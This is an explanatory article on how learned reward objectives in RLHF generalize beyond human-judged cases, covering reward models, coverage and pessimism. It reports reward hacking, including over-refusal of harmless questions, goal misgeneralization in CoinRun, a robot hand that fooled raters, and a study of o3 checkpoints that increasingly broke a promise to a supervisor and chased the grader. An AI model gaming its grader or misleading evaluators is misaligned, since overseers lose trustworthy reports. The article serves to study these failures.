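# When a learned objective should generalize beyond the examples humans judged

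## Learned objectives and the cases humans have judged

A learned objective is a rule for scoring an AI system's behavior that developers infer from human judgments instead of writing by hand. Developers use one when people can recognize good behavior but nobody can write a formula for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. It is unclear how to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, but most people can watch two attempts and say which went better.

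The usual technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. A designer ordinarily specifies that reward, but in RLHF it comes from people's judgments of what the system does. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern form to two papers that independently proposed learning from preferences in 2011. By 2023 RLHF had become the main way of tuning large language models, and *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat among the models trained with it.

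Machines can produce behavior faster than people can judge it. In the 2017 experiments, people watched pairs of one- or two-second video clips and marked the better one. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 such comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the systems did, and a fitted model scored the rest. The judged set (the cases that a person or an accepted stand-in has rated or compared) is therefore a small part of what a learned objective has to score.

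### From comparisons to a score

Developers train a reward model on the judged set, and it can then score any case, judged or not. For language models, they usually build it by adding to an existing language model a small final layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and a response.

People find it easier to compare two responses than to grade one, so the model has to recover scores from comparisons. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry formula, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives step by step. If two responses have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a judge prefers response 1 is

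$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose response 1 scores 2 and response 2 scores 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that judges will prefer response 1 in 73% of comparisons. Training minimizes the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), summed over the judged pairs. If the judge chose response 1, this pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If the judge chose response 2, it adds 1.31, and training lowers response 1's score relative to response 2's. If 100 judges compared the pair and 73 chose response 1, a gap of 1 would be almost exactly the best fit.

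The formula uses only the differences between scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would fit just as well as 2 and 1. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that the constant added to the scores can even vary from prompt to prompt, which makes raw scores from two separately trained reward models hard to compare.

The loss contains a term only for each judged pair, so it does not constrain the score of a response that people have not compared with anything. The network scores such a response with the same weights, using whatever features helped to predict the judged comparisons. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives length as an example. If judges tended to prefer longer answers, the model may learn to score length itself, and a long, empty answer that nobody has seen will then score well.

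### Training a policy on the score

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its outputs or actions. For a language model, it is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reference policy is the policy before this stage of training, or the one whose outputs people judged.

Developers could train the policy to maximize the reward model's score and nothing else. Casper and colleagues note that language models under that regime often end up producing nonsensical text. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, therefore subtracted a penalty from the score:

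$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}.$$

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy in training, ρ the reference policy, and β the weight of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and training has made a response ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy, the penalty lowers the response's score by 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23. Averaged over the policy's responses, the penalty equals β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. This objective is still standard, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it in the same form.

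The policy that maximizes the penalized objective gives each response a probability proportional to $\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If the reference policy produces two responses equally often and their scores differ by 0.2, the higher-scoring one becomes about 7.4 times as likely as the other when β is 0.1, but only about 1.2 times as likely when β is 1.

That expression does not include whether anyone judged either response. Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty partly to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid, and it does this to the extent that judges saw outputs typical of the reference policy. Eisenstein and colleagues observe that in practice the judged outputs generally come from some other model. The penalty also doesn't depend on quality, so making an excellent answer ten times as likely incurs the same penalty as making a flattering one ten times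 as likely.

### What score should an unjudged case get?

A system can handle cases humans haven't judged in two ways. The extrapolating approach takes the reward model's score for an unjudged case as its value and optimizes that score like any other. The judged-only approach uses values only where the judged examples support them. Elsewhere, it uses a default, applies a penalty, or abstains by declining to act or asking.

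The extrapolating approach risks reward hacking, in which the reward model's score rises while the true reward falls or fails to rise. The true reward is the score that the intended human judgment would give, and developers know it at most for the examples humans judged. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports a case in which language models trained with heavy weight on harmlessness began to refuse harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave those refusals high scores, but a second reward model not used in training penalized them. Neither scorer is human, but it is hard to imagine a human judge favoring the refusals.

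*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house where the attic, bedroom and kitchen matter equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, and the true reward reverses that order. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, even though it omits the kitchen. When every policy is allowed, including those that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies as the true reward does or, trivially, if one of the two rewards is constant.

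*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) sets a weaker condition, requiring only that the proxy correlate with the true reward on the behavior of a base policy. Hacking then occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy achieved. This seems closer to what happens with a reward model, which predicts judgments tolerably well on the outputs people saw but can fail on the outputs that training produces. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats the divergence between proxy and true reward as something to measure case by case, since the true reward can rise, stall or fall as the proxy rises.

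The judged-only approach has a different weakness, under-specification, which means that several objectives or policies fit the judged set equally well but differ elsewhere. The equation x + y = 10 is under-specified because x = 5, y = 5 satisfies it and so does x = 9, y = 1. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, apply the term to any training procedure that could return many different models with about equal accuracy on held-out data, meaning data of the same kind that the developers kept out of training. If a system commits to values only on judged cases, its behavior in all other cases depends on the default rather than on the judgments.

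Extrapolation settles the open values partly by accident, so it doesn't remove this problem. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, which differed only in the random seeds used in initial training and later fine-tuning. Their accuracies on held-out comparisons typically varied by about a percentage point or less. The researchers then had a language model write 16 responses to a prompt and checked which one each reward model scored highest. For summaries and for assistant dialogue, two reward models with different seeds in initial training gave their top scores to different responses more than half the time.

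A learned objective also depends on the model it is trained from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" the Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model favored variants of "Freedom". The human comparisons had evidently not settled the question, and the difference came from the starting models.

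Few real methods are at either extreme. RLHF with a penalty extrapolates, but the penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the judged pairs with no separate reward model, but the resulting policy still has to answer prompts outside those pairs, and its probabilities imply a reward for every response. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) describes a weakness of DPO that follows from the Bradley–Terry formula. Most preference datasets hold only one or a few judgments per pair. If the only judge chose response 1, the best-fitting probability that response 1 is preferred is 100%. No finite score gap can produce that probability, so DPO tends to push the implied rewards toward infinity. A method can therefore draw overly strong conclusions from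 the judged pairs even if it stays close to them.

### Three actions

For example, suppose a system must take one of three actions, which people rate on a scale from 0 to 1. People have rated action A 100 times, with a mean of 0.60, and action B four times, with a mean of 0.70. Nobody has rated action C, but a reward model fitted to ratings of other actions predicts a rating of 0.90 for it.

| Action | Judgments | Score | Source of the score |
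|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.60 | mean rating |
| B | 4 | 0.70 | mean rating |
| C | 0 | 0.90 | reward model's prediction |

A system that extrapolates chooses C. A system limited to cases humans have judged rules C out. It chooses B if it compares mean scores, but may choose A if it also lowers scores where there are few judgments.

None of these choices is plainly right. B's lead over A is fragile because lowering one of B's four ratings by 0.4 would make the two means equal, while the same change to one of A's ratings would move A's mean by 0.004. The prediction for C could be almost 0.20 too high and C would still beat B's mean. We can't tell from the 0.90 alone how likely a larger error is, since that depends chiefly on which actions people judged and how much C resembles them. If C is a minor variant of actions that hundreds of raters liked, there may be better evidence for C than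 for B. If it resembles nothing in the judged set, the 0.90 could be an accident of the random seed.

Ruling out C can also lose reward. If C's true reward is 0.90, a system that never takes unjudged actions gives up about 0.20 on every decision and collects no evidence that would correct the mistake. The judged-only approach can choose here only because A and B are available. It would have no basis for choosing between C and another unjudged action.

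### Kinds of unjudged case

How far to trust the 0.90 depends on what kind of unjudged case C is.

C may be similar to judged cases: a new response to a familiar sort of prompt, from the same model whose outputs people rated. Developers can measure the error in such cases with held-out comparisons, and it is not small. The reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues matched human choices between summaries of Reddit posts about 66% to 71% of the time, depending on model size. Part of the error comes from disagreement among the judges. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of only 63% to 77% between human evaluators, or between evaluators and researchers. The person whose preferences count in C must also be similar to the people who judged the earlier cases. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether 24 leading reward models could pick the response that suited a particular user's preference,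 and the best did so 49.27% of the time.

Or C may be unlike anything in the judged set but easy for people to judge if asked. Held-out accuracy is a poor guide in this case. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which a reward model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.69% when the experimenters replaced some words in the responses with random ones. Policy training can produce behavior much less like the judged examples. When Christiano and colleagues fitted a reward model only to judgments from the start of training, their system for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. A person shown one of those rallies could have immediately rated it poorly.

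Fresh judgments can help a lot in such cases. Ziegler and colleagues compared two summarizing policies, one whose reward model kept receiving new judgments during training and one whose reward model had only the initial batch. Human labelers preferred the first policy 71% of the time. On simpler tasks, such as continuing a text in a cheerful style, the extra judgments made no clear difference. Since people cannot judge everything, some developers now request the comparisons likely to be most informative, as *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes.

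Finally, C may be beyond what people can judge. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, note that training on human judgments fails when a task is too complicated for a human to evaluate directly. People will still answer if asked, and their answers will look like all the others in the judged set. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object, which raters saw only in flat images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, and the raters could not tell this from grasping. Restricting a system to judged cases does not prevent this kind of error, because the error is in the judgments.

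It can also be hard to tell which kind of case one is facing. In a study that Casper and colleagues cite, evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries, even though summarizing a passage looks like a routine task that people can check.

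## What judged cases settle about unjudged ones

Whether judged cases determine the score of an unjudged one depends on the forms the learned objective can take. The simplest common form is a linear reward. It describes each answer by a few numbers called features, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results. In symbols, r = θ·φ, where φ is the list of features and θ is the list of weights.

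Suppose the features are accuracy and length, and they are equal in every answer people judged. The judged answers have features (2, 2), (5, 5) and (8, 8), and people rated them 2, 5 and 8. An unjudged answer has accuracy 0 and length 10.

| Weights (accuracy, length) | Score of (2, 2) | Score of (5, 5) | Score of (8, 8) | Score of (0, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
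| (0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 |

All three sets of weights reproduce the ratings exactly but give the new answer different scores. Any weights that add up to 1 fit equally well, including (3, −2), which gives the new answer −20, so the ratings place no limit on its score. More ratings of the same kind wouldn't help, and neither would comparisons, because the two answers in each pair would differ by the same amount in accuracy as in length. Testing on held-out answers wouldn't reveal the problem either if the two features were also equal in those answers.

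### When the score is fixed

Judged cases fix the score of a new case if its features lie in the span of the judged features, meaning they are a sum of multiples of the judged features. If φ = c₁φ₁ + c₂φ₂, every set of weights that fits the ratings r₁ and r₂ gives the new case the score c₁r₁ + c₂r₂. The answer (20, 20) is four times (5, 5), so its score must be 20, even though nobody judged an answer nearly that long.

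When the new features lie outside the span of the judged ones, the weights can change in some direction that leaves every judged score the same but changes the new score. In the example, that direction is (1, −1), which raises the weight on accuracy and lowers the weight on length by the same amount. Adding a multiple of it to the weights can change the score of (0, 10) by any amount.

A single well-chosen judgment can fix this. If people also rate an answer with features (3, 1) and give it a 3, only the weights (1, 0) still fit, so the score of (0, 10) must be 0. But a score can be badly supported even when the case is inside the span of the judged ones. Here, the features (0, 10) equal 7.5 times (2, 2) minus 5 times (3, 1), so an error of 0.2 in the rating of (3, 1) becomes an error of 1 in the new score.

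### Measuring distance from the judged cases

The uncertainty norm turns this yes-or-no test into a matter of degree:

$$\|\phi\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}=\sqrt{\phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi},\qquad \Sigma=\lambda I+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i\phi_i^\top.$$

The matrix Σ adds up the features of the n judged cases, so it is larger in directions that more of them share. Its inverse is smaller in those directions, so the norm is large for a case that depends on a rarely judged direction. The term λI adds a small constant λ in every direction so that Σ has an inverse even when the judged cases leave a direction out. With comparisons, each φᵢ is the difference between the features of the two answers.

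If 100 judged answers all have features (5, 5) and λ is 1, the norm is 0.1 for another answer at (5, 5), 0.4 for one at (20, 20) and 7.1 for one at (0, 10). Ordinary distance reverses the order of the last two, since (20, 20) is about 21 units from the judged answers and (0, 10) is only about 7.

Under the standard assumptions that each rating contains independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, and that each weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the norm is the score's remaining standard deviation after the judgments. The best estimate for (0, 10) is about 5, so the score should be reported as 5 plus or minus 7.1, but a reward model outputs only the estimate.

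The norm also shows which new judgments would be useful. Ten more answers, five at (6, 4) and five at (4, 6), would lower the norm of (0, 10) from 7.1 to 1.5. Ten thousand more answers at (5, 5) would leave it at 7.1, though they would lower the norm of (5, 5), which shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of their number.

Methods that reduce the scores of uncertain cases often subtract a multiple of this norm. But the norm depends only on the features, not the ratings, so it can't be used to detect that a linear reward is the wrong form. If readers lose patience with any answer longer than 12, the true reward of (20, 20) may be very low, but its norm is still 0.4. For a case outside the span, the norm also depends heavily on the developer's choice of λ. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.01 raises the norm of (0, 10) to 71.

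Applying the norm to a language model also requires choosing features. The usual choice is the inputs to the reward model's final layer, because that layer is linear. (A generative reward model, which writes its judgment as text, has no such layer.) Training shapes these inputs too, so if the network never learned to represent some quality of an answer, they will not show that the quality is new.

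### How fast the error shrinks

Coverage usually means how much probability the data distribution gives to the behavior a policy would produce. Feature coverage is weaker and requires only that the data cover the feature directions that new cases use. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) worked out what feature coverage guarantees for the penalized objective that RLHF maximizes.

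They assume a linear reward with bounded features and bounded weights. They also assume that the true reward is available for the responses to n training prompts, so their system doesn't have to infer it from comparisons. The remaining prompts are unjudged. V is the covariance matrix of the features across the policy's possible responses to a prompt, averaged over the n training prompts. The gradient of the training objective is V(θ* − θ), where θ* is the true set of weights and θ is the set being trained. If V is invertible, the gradient is zero only at θ*, so training that reaches a zero gradient has found the true weights exactly.

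Li and colleagues prove that this happens with high probability once there are enough prompts, if the features vary in every direction on average. The number of prompts needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, and also grows as the variation in the least-covered direction shrinks. They consider full coverage unrealistic because a limited range of prompts usually leaves some directions out.

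Their main theorem therefore allows cases whose features lie partly outside the span of V. It assumes that the largest part outside the span, across all possible cases, shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. Under that condition, the learned policy falls short of the best one by an amount of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, so halving the shortfall takes about four times as many prompts. The rate does not depend on the number of features, although the constant gets worse when V covers some of its directions much more thinly than others. Simulations with 24 and 32 features matched the predicted rate.

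This result depends mostly on the assumption about the remainder. In the accuracy and length example, the remainder for (0, 10) is about 7.1 however many answers with equal features people judge, so the theorem doesn't apply. Developers can use the theorem to see how quickly error falls if their data keep spreading into new directions, but not to check whether this is happening. It also assumes true rewards for all the responses to a prompt, which is much more than human raters provide. Li and colleagues warn that the linear assumption could lead people to underestimate alignment errors in safety-critical uses.

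### Extrapolating with assumed structure

The example fixes the score of (20, 20) only because it assumes a linear reward. Other assumptions about structure can also support predictions far from the data. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) studies inputs outside the data's support, which had no chance of appearing in training. In one test, ordinary neural networks trained on numbers from 20 to 40 fitted that range well but failed between 10 and 20 and between 40 and 50.

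Their alternative, bilinear transduction, predicts the value at a new point x by way of a training point x′, called the anchor:

$$h(x)=f(x-x')\cdot g(x').$$

One network, f, turns the difference between the points into a list of numbers. A second network, g, turns the anchor into another list, and the prediction is the inner product of the two lists. During training, the system predicts each training point's label from every other training point. For a new point, it picks an anchor whose difference from the new point resembles a difference between two training points.

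Suppose the new point is 45. With 30 as the anchor, the difference is 15, which is also the difference between the training points 20 and 35. The anchor 30 and the difference 15 both appeared in training, but never together. The system now has to handle a new combination of familiar parts instead of an unfamiliar point.

To see why that can help, imagine a table with a row for each difference and a column for each anchor.

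| | Anchor 1 | Anchor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Difference 2 | 5 | ? |

Suppose a two-by-two table has 2 and 5 in its first row, 6 below the 2, and a missing entry below the 5. If every entry is a number for its row times a number for its column, the missing entry must be 6 × 5 / 2 = 15. Without that assumption, it could be any number. Describing each row and column with a longer list of numbers allows richer patterns but requires a larger block of known entries.

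Netanyahu and colleagues prove a bound on the error for new cases under three conditions. The training data must cover three blocks of such a table, with new cases allowed in the fourth. The true function must have exactly the bilinear form, with bounded values. The known block must not be degenerate, as it would be if the 2 in the example were a 0. If these conditions hold and the training error is small enough, the error on new cases is at most κ²(1 + 64M⁴/σ⁴) times the training error. Here κ measures how thinly the data cover the three blocks, M bounds the function's values, and σ measures how far the known block is from degenerate. Because κ is at least 3 by definition, the factor is at least 585 when M and σ are equal, which makes the guarantee loose, though most extrapolation has no guarantee at all.

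In the experiments, the method extrapolated accurately on periodic functions and much less well on a polynomial. Periodic functions have the structure it needs. For example, sin(x′ + d) = sin d · cos x′ + cos d · sin x′, which is an inner product of two short lists. The method also reached only about one width of the training range beyond the data, because points farther out differ from every anchor by more than any difference seen in training. With training points from 20 to 40, it could reach from about 0 to 60.

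In a harder test, a simulated robot learned to push an object to goals on one side of a table and then had to push it to goals on the other. The average final error was 0.02 with bilinear transduction and 0.258 with an ordinary network, while the expert demonstrator's was 0.012. A version that used anchors and differences but let an unrestricted network combine them had an error of 0.159, so the bilinear restriction accounted for most of the improvement. On the easier task of reaching for a goal, a plain linear model did as well as bilinear transduction.

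*Compositional Conservatism*, published in 2024, applies the same idea to offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a fixed dataset. Applying it to human judgments would be harder, because the method needs a representation in which subtracting one case from another is meaningful, as it is for positions on a table. It isn't obvious what the difference between two essays would be, or why a judge's opinion of an essay should factor in this way.

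### Policies that fit the reward and pursue something else

Even a perfect reward on every training case can leave the policy under-specified.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. The best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, the only points in the game. The researchers trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, with the coin always at the far right.

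The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward function contained no error, but "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward on all 100,000 training levels, much as accuracy and length had in the judged answers.

A few informative cases made a large difference here, as did the ten extra answers above. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, agents went for it far more reliably, and randomizing its position in more levels helped further.

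The agent's own estimates of value did not predict its behavior either. The training method uses an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave high values to the end of a level whether or not a coin was there, with the highest value just before the end wall. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall passable, the actor went through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the spot the critic valued most. The actor and critic had generalized differently, even though they were trained together on the same rewards.

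Distinguishing cases do not always help this much. In a maze version, an agent learned to find cheese in the upper right corner. The researchers then scattered the cheese over a region around that corner, so heading for the corner no longer always worked. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) found a more extreme case in a small language model. They trained it on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each prompt also contained a suggestion from "another person", and they varied how often that suggestion was right. When it was right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. Wrong suggestions had almost no effect on models trained with suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time.

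Cases that separate two rules do little good if the system can't readily learn the intended one. In the 50% condition, about half of the 1,600 training questions separated "give the correct answer" from "follow the suggestion", but the model still learned to follow the suggestion. Soubki and colleagues explain such changes with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. A habit spreads during training to the extent that it is correlated with the responses whose probability training raises. Following a suggestion that is right half the time is more accurate than guessing among four options, and for a model with half a billion parameters it was probably also more accurate than doing the arithmetic. In CoinRun, 2% of levels may have made such a difference because a coin is easy to see.

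### Policies that track the grader

The rule "go right" loses points when the coin is moved, but the rule "work out what the grader rewards and do that" would never lose points in training. A grader is whatever process scores the system's outputs. Whenever an accurate grader scores a case, this second rule earns as much as doing what the developers intend. The two differ only where there is no grader or the grader is wrong, and where the grader is wrong, training favors the rule that follows the grader.

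Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call this tendency reward-seeking and measure it by how much a model's behavior changes with its beliefs about the grader. In one of their examples, from late in the training of OpenAI's o3, a user asked for an odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. They chose that example by hand, and such cases are a poor basis for measurement because a capable model may suspect that a grader mentioned in a prompt is a test.

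They therefore changed the model's beliefs through training. Two copies of a model learned from thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. For one copy, the documents indicated that the grader prefers one style of code and that users prefer another. For the other copy, the preferences were swapped. The measure is the difference between the copies in how often they use a given style:

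$$\text{gap}=\text{rate}(\text{grader wants it, users don't})-\text{rate}(\text{users want it, grader doesn't}).$$

The parties' preferences must conflict. In early trials that described only one party's preference, models often inferred that everyone else shared it, so the researchers could not tell whose preference the model was trying to satisfy.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, applies the method to four saved versions of o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favor grew between the early and late versions, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Gaps between parties other than the grader changed much less. The trend was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

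In a second experiment, honesty conflicted with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish only by using it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each condition, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader wanted. The late version thus behaved honestly mostly when the grader wanted honesty and the leadership did not. It had already broken the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents about honesty account for most of the change. A second evaluation, which tempted the model to falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

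Decent evidence suggests that the method measures what it should. Højmark and colleagues tested it on an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, that Redwood Research had separately trained to cheat on coding tests. The average gap in the grader's favor was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. In a second model, which Redwood had independently judged to have picked up the cheating less strongly, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. The method was less accurate on a model trained to please users, where it wrongly showed a slight lean toward the grader on three of four evaluations. The o3 result comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks, so it is uncertain how far it extends to other models and longer work.

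More varied training helped in CoinRun because it exposed the wrong rule. It may not help here, since a model that correctly anticipates its grader scores well on any new task that a grader can score. *Physics of RL*, which analyzes a mathematical toy model, goes further and suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Attention to the grader raises the score in every environment, so varied training reinforces it more than a habit that works in only one.

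### Acting where no value exists

A policy acts in every case it meets, even if its developer declines to give unjudged cases any value. The CoinRun agent, for example, competently ran past a coin in the middle of a level, though nobody had assigned a value to doing so.

The accuracy and length example shows how this happens without any reward model. Suppose a policy chooses between two answers, and its log-odds for one over the other equal the weighted difference in their features. The weights for accuracy and length start at (0, 0). Training on judged pairs, which differ equally in accuracy and length, moves both weights together, say to (0.5, 0.5). An unjudged prompt then offers a short, accurate answer with features (4, 0) and a long, inaccurate one with features (0, 10). Before training, the policy was equally likely to pick either. After training, it picks the long, inaccurate one 95%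 of the time, because training on judgments about other answers changed the weights it uses here.

Leaving a case out of the objective therefore removes only the direct influence of training on that case. To control the system's behavior there, developers have to act on the policy itself, for instance with a default action or a rule for abstaining. Such a rule has to recognize unfamiliar cases, and if the system learns it from examples, it can generalize wrongly too. A policy that tracks its grader may change its behavior precisely because there is no grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that the approval it was pursuing is then undefined, and nothing ties its actions to what the developers intended.

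## Coverage: how far a fixed dataset supports a policy

The uncertainty norm measures how well the judged cases support the score of a single answer. A policy produces many answers, some much more often than others, so deciding whether to trust it requires a measure for the whole mix, which the coverage coefficient provides.

### The coverage coefficient

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use a standard definition. For a prompt x, a target policy π and the reference policy ρ that produced the judged outputs, the coverage coefficient is

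$$C^{\pi}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}\right]=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y\mid x)^2}{\rho(y\mid x)}.$$

The coverage coefficient is the average ratio of an output's probability under the target policy to its probability under the reference policy, taken over the target policy's outputs. It is 1 when the two policies are identical and grows as they differ more, so a high coefficient means poor coverage. It is infinite if the target policy can produce an output that the reference policy never does.

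Suppose there are three possible responses to a prompt, and the reference policy almost never gives response C.

| Response | Reference policy | Policy P | Policy Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0 |
| C | 0.01 | 0 | 0.50 |

For policy P, the ratios are 0.2 for A and 1.84 for B, and their weighted average is 0.10 × 0.2 + 0.90 × 1.84, or about 1.67. For policy Q, the ratios are 1 for A and 50 for C, and their weighted average is 0.50 × 1 + 0.50 × 50 = 25.5. If Q put only 10% of its weight on C and split the rest evenly between A and B, its coefficient would fall to about 1.8.

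The coefficient limits how much a reward model's error can grow when the policy changes. If e(y) is the error in the score of response y, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\left|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]\right|\le\sqrt{C^{\pi}}\cdot\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[e^2]}.$$

The last factor is the root-mean-square error on the reference policy's outputs. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward model is exactly right about A and B but gives C a 1 when it deserves a 0. Its root-mean-square error is then 0.1, because only one reference output in a hundred is a C. The average error is zero on policy P's outputs and 0.5 on policy Q's, just under the limit of 0.505. Testing the reward model on held-out reference outputs would give the same reassuring 0.1 whichever policy the developer meant to use. (Huang and colleagues also prove that no method working from an imperfect reward model can escape this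 dependence on coverage in the worst case.)

### Covering every policy or one good policy

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, distinguish two coverage conditions by which policies the data must cover. Single-policy concentrability requires good coverage of one policy, usually the best one. All-policy concentrability, which they call uniform, requires good coverage of every policy the learner could adopt. They measure coverage by the largest ratio instead of the average, but the two agree for a policy that always gives the same response. In tasks with many steps, the ratio compares how often the policy and the data reach each combination of situation and action.

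If B is the best response in the table, the policy that always gives B has a coefficient of 1/0.49, or about 2. The all-policy coefficient is 100, because one possible policy always gives C.

All-policy coverage becomes impractical as the number of possible outputs grows. With k possible outputs, at least one has a probability of 1/k or less in the data, so the all-policy coefficient is at least k. A language model that writes 53 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10²⁴⁹ possible outputs. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) uses a weaker version that counts only actions that score highest under at least one of the reward functions being considered. This helps when the developer can rule out most reward functions in advance.

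### Why a pessimistic learner needs less

A greedy learner picks the action with the highest estimated reward, regardless of how little data the estimate is based on. Rashidinejad and colleagues describe a case where this approach fails even though nearly all the data come from the best action. The best action always gives a reward of 0.5, and each of the others gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise.

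Say there are 1,000 ratings, 980 of the best action and one each of 20 others. The chance that at least one of the 20 got a rating of 1 is 99.7%. The greedy learner then chooses that action, because its average rating is 1, and loses 0.25 on every later decision. With 10,000 ratings in the same proportions, it would still choose wrongly about a third of the time. In both cases, the coefficient for the best action is only 1.02, while the all-policy coefficient is 1,000.

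Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, explain the failure by splitting up the loss. Write μ(a) for the true average reward of an action, μ̂(a) for its estimate, a* for the best action and â for the chosen one. Then

$$\mu(a^*)-\mu(\hat a)=[\mu(a^*)-\hat\mu(a^*)]+[\hat\mu(a^*)-\hat\mu(\hat a)]+[\hat\mu(\hat a)-\mu(\hat a)].$$

The middle bracket can't be positive, because the learner chose the action with the highest estimate. The left bracket is the error on the best action. Which action is best does not depend on the data, so this error averages out to zero across datasets. The right bracket is how much the learner overestimates the action it chose. This error does not average out, because overestimating an action often leads the learner to choose it. Jin and colleagues call this term spurious correlation. To keep it small, a greedy learner needs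 accurate estimates for every action it might choose, which amounts to all-policy coverage.

A pessimistic learner scores each case by a low estimate of its value, and the estimate is lower where there is less data. Suppose the learner subtracts from each estimate a penalty Γ(a) at least as large as the estimate's error. The lowered estimates then never exceed the true rewards, so the right bracket can no longer be positive. The left bracket grows, but to at most 2Γ(a*). The total loss is therefore at most 2Γ(a*), which depends only on how much data there is about the best action. In the example, the penalty that Rashidinejad and colleagues use would take about 0.07 off the best action and 2.3 off an action with a single rating, so the learner would no longer choose the lucky action.

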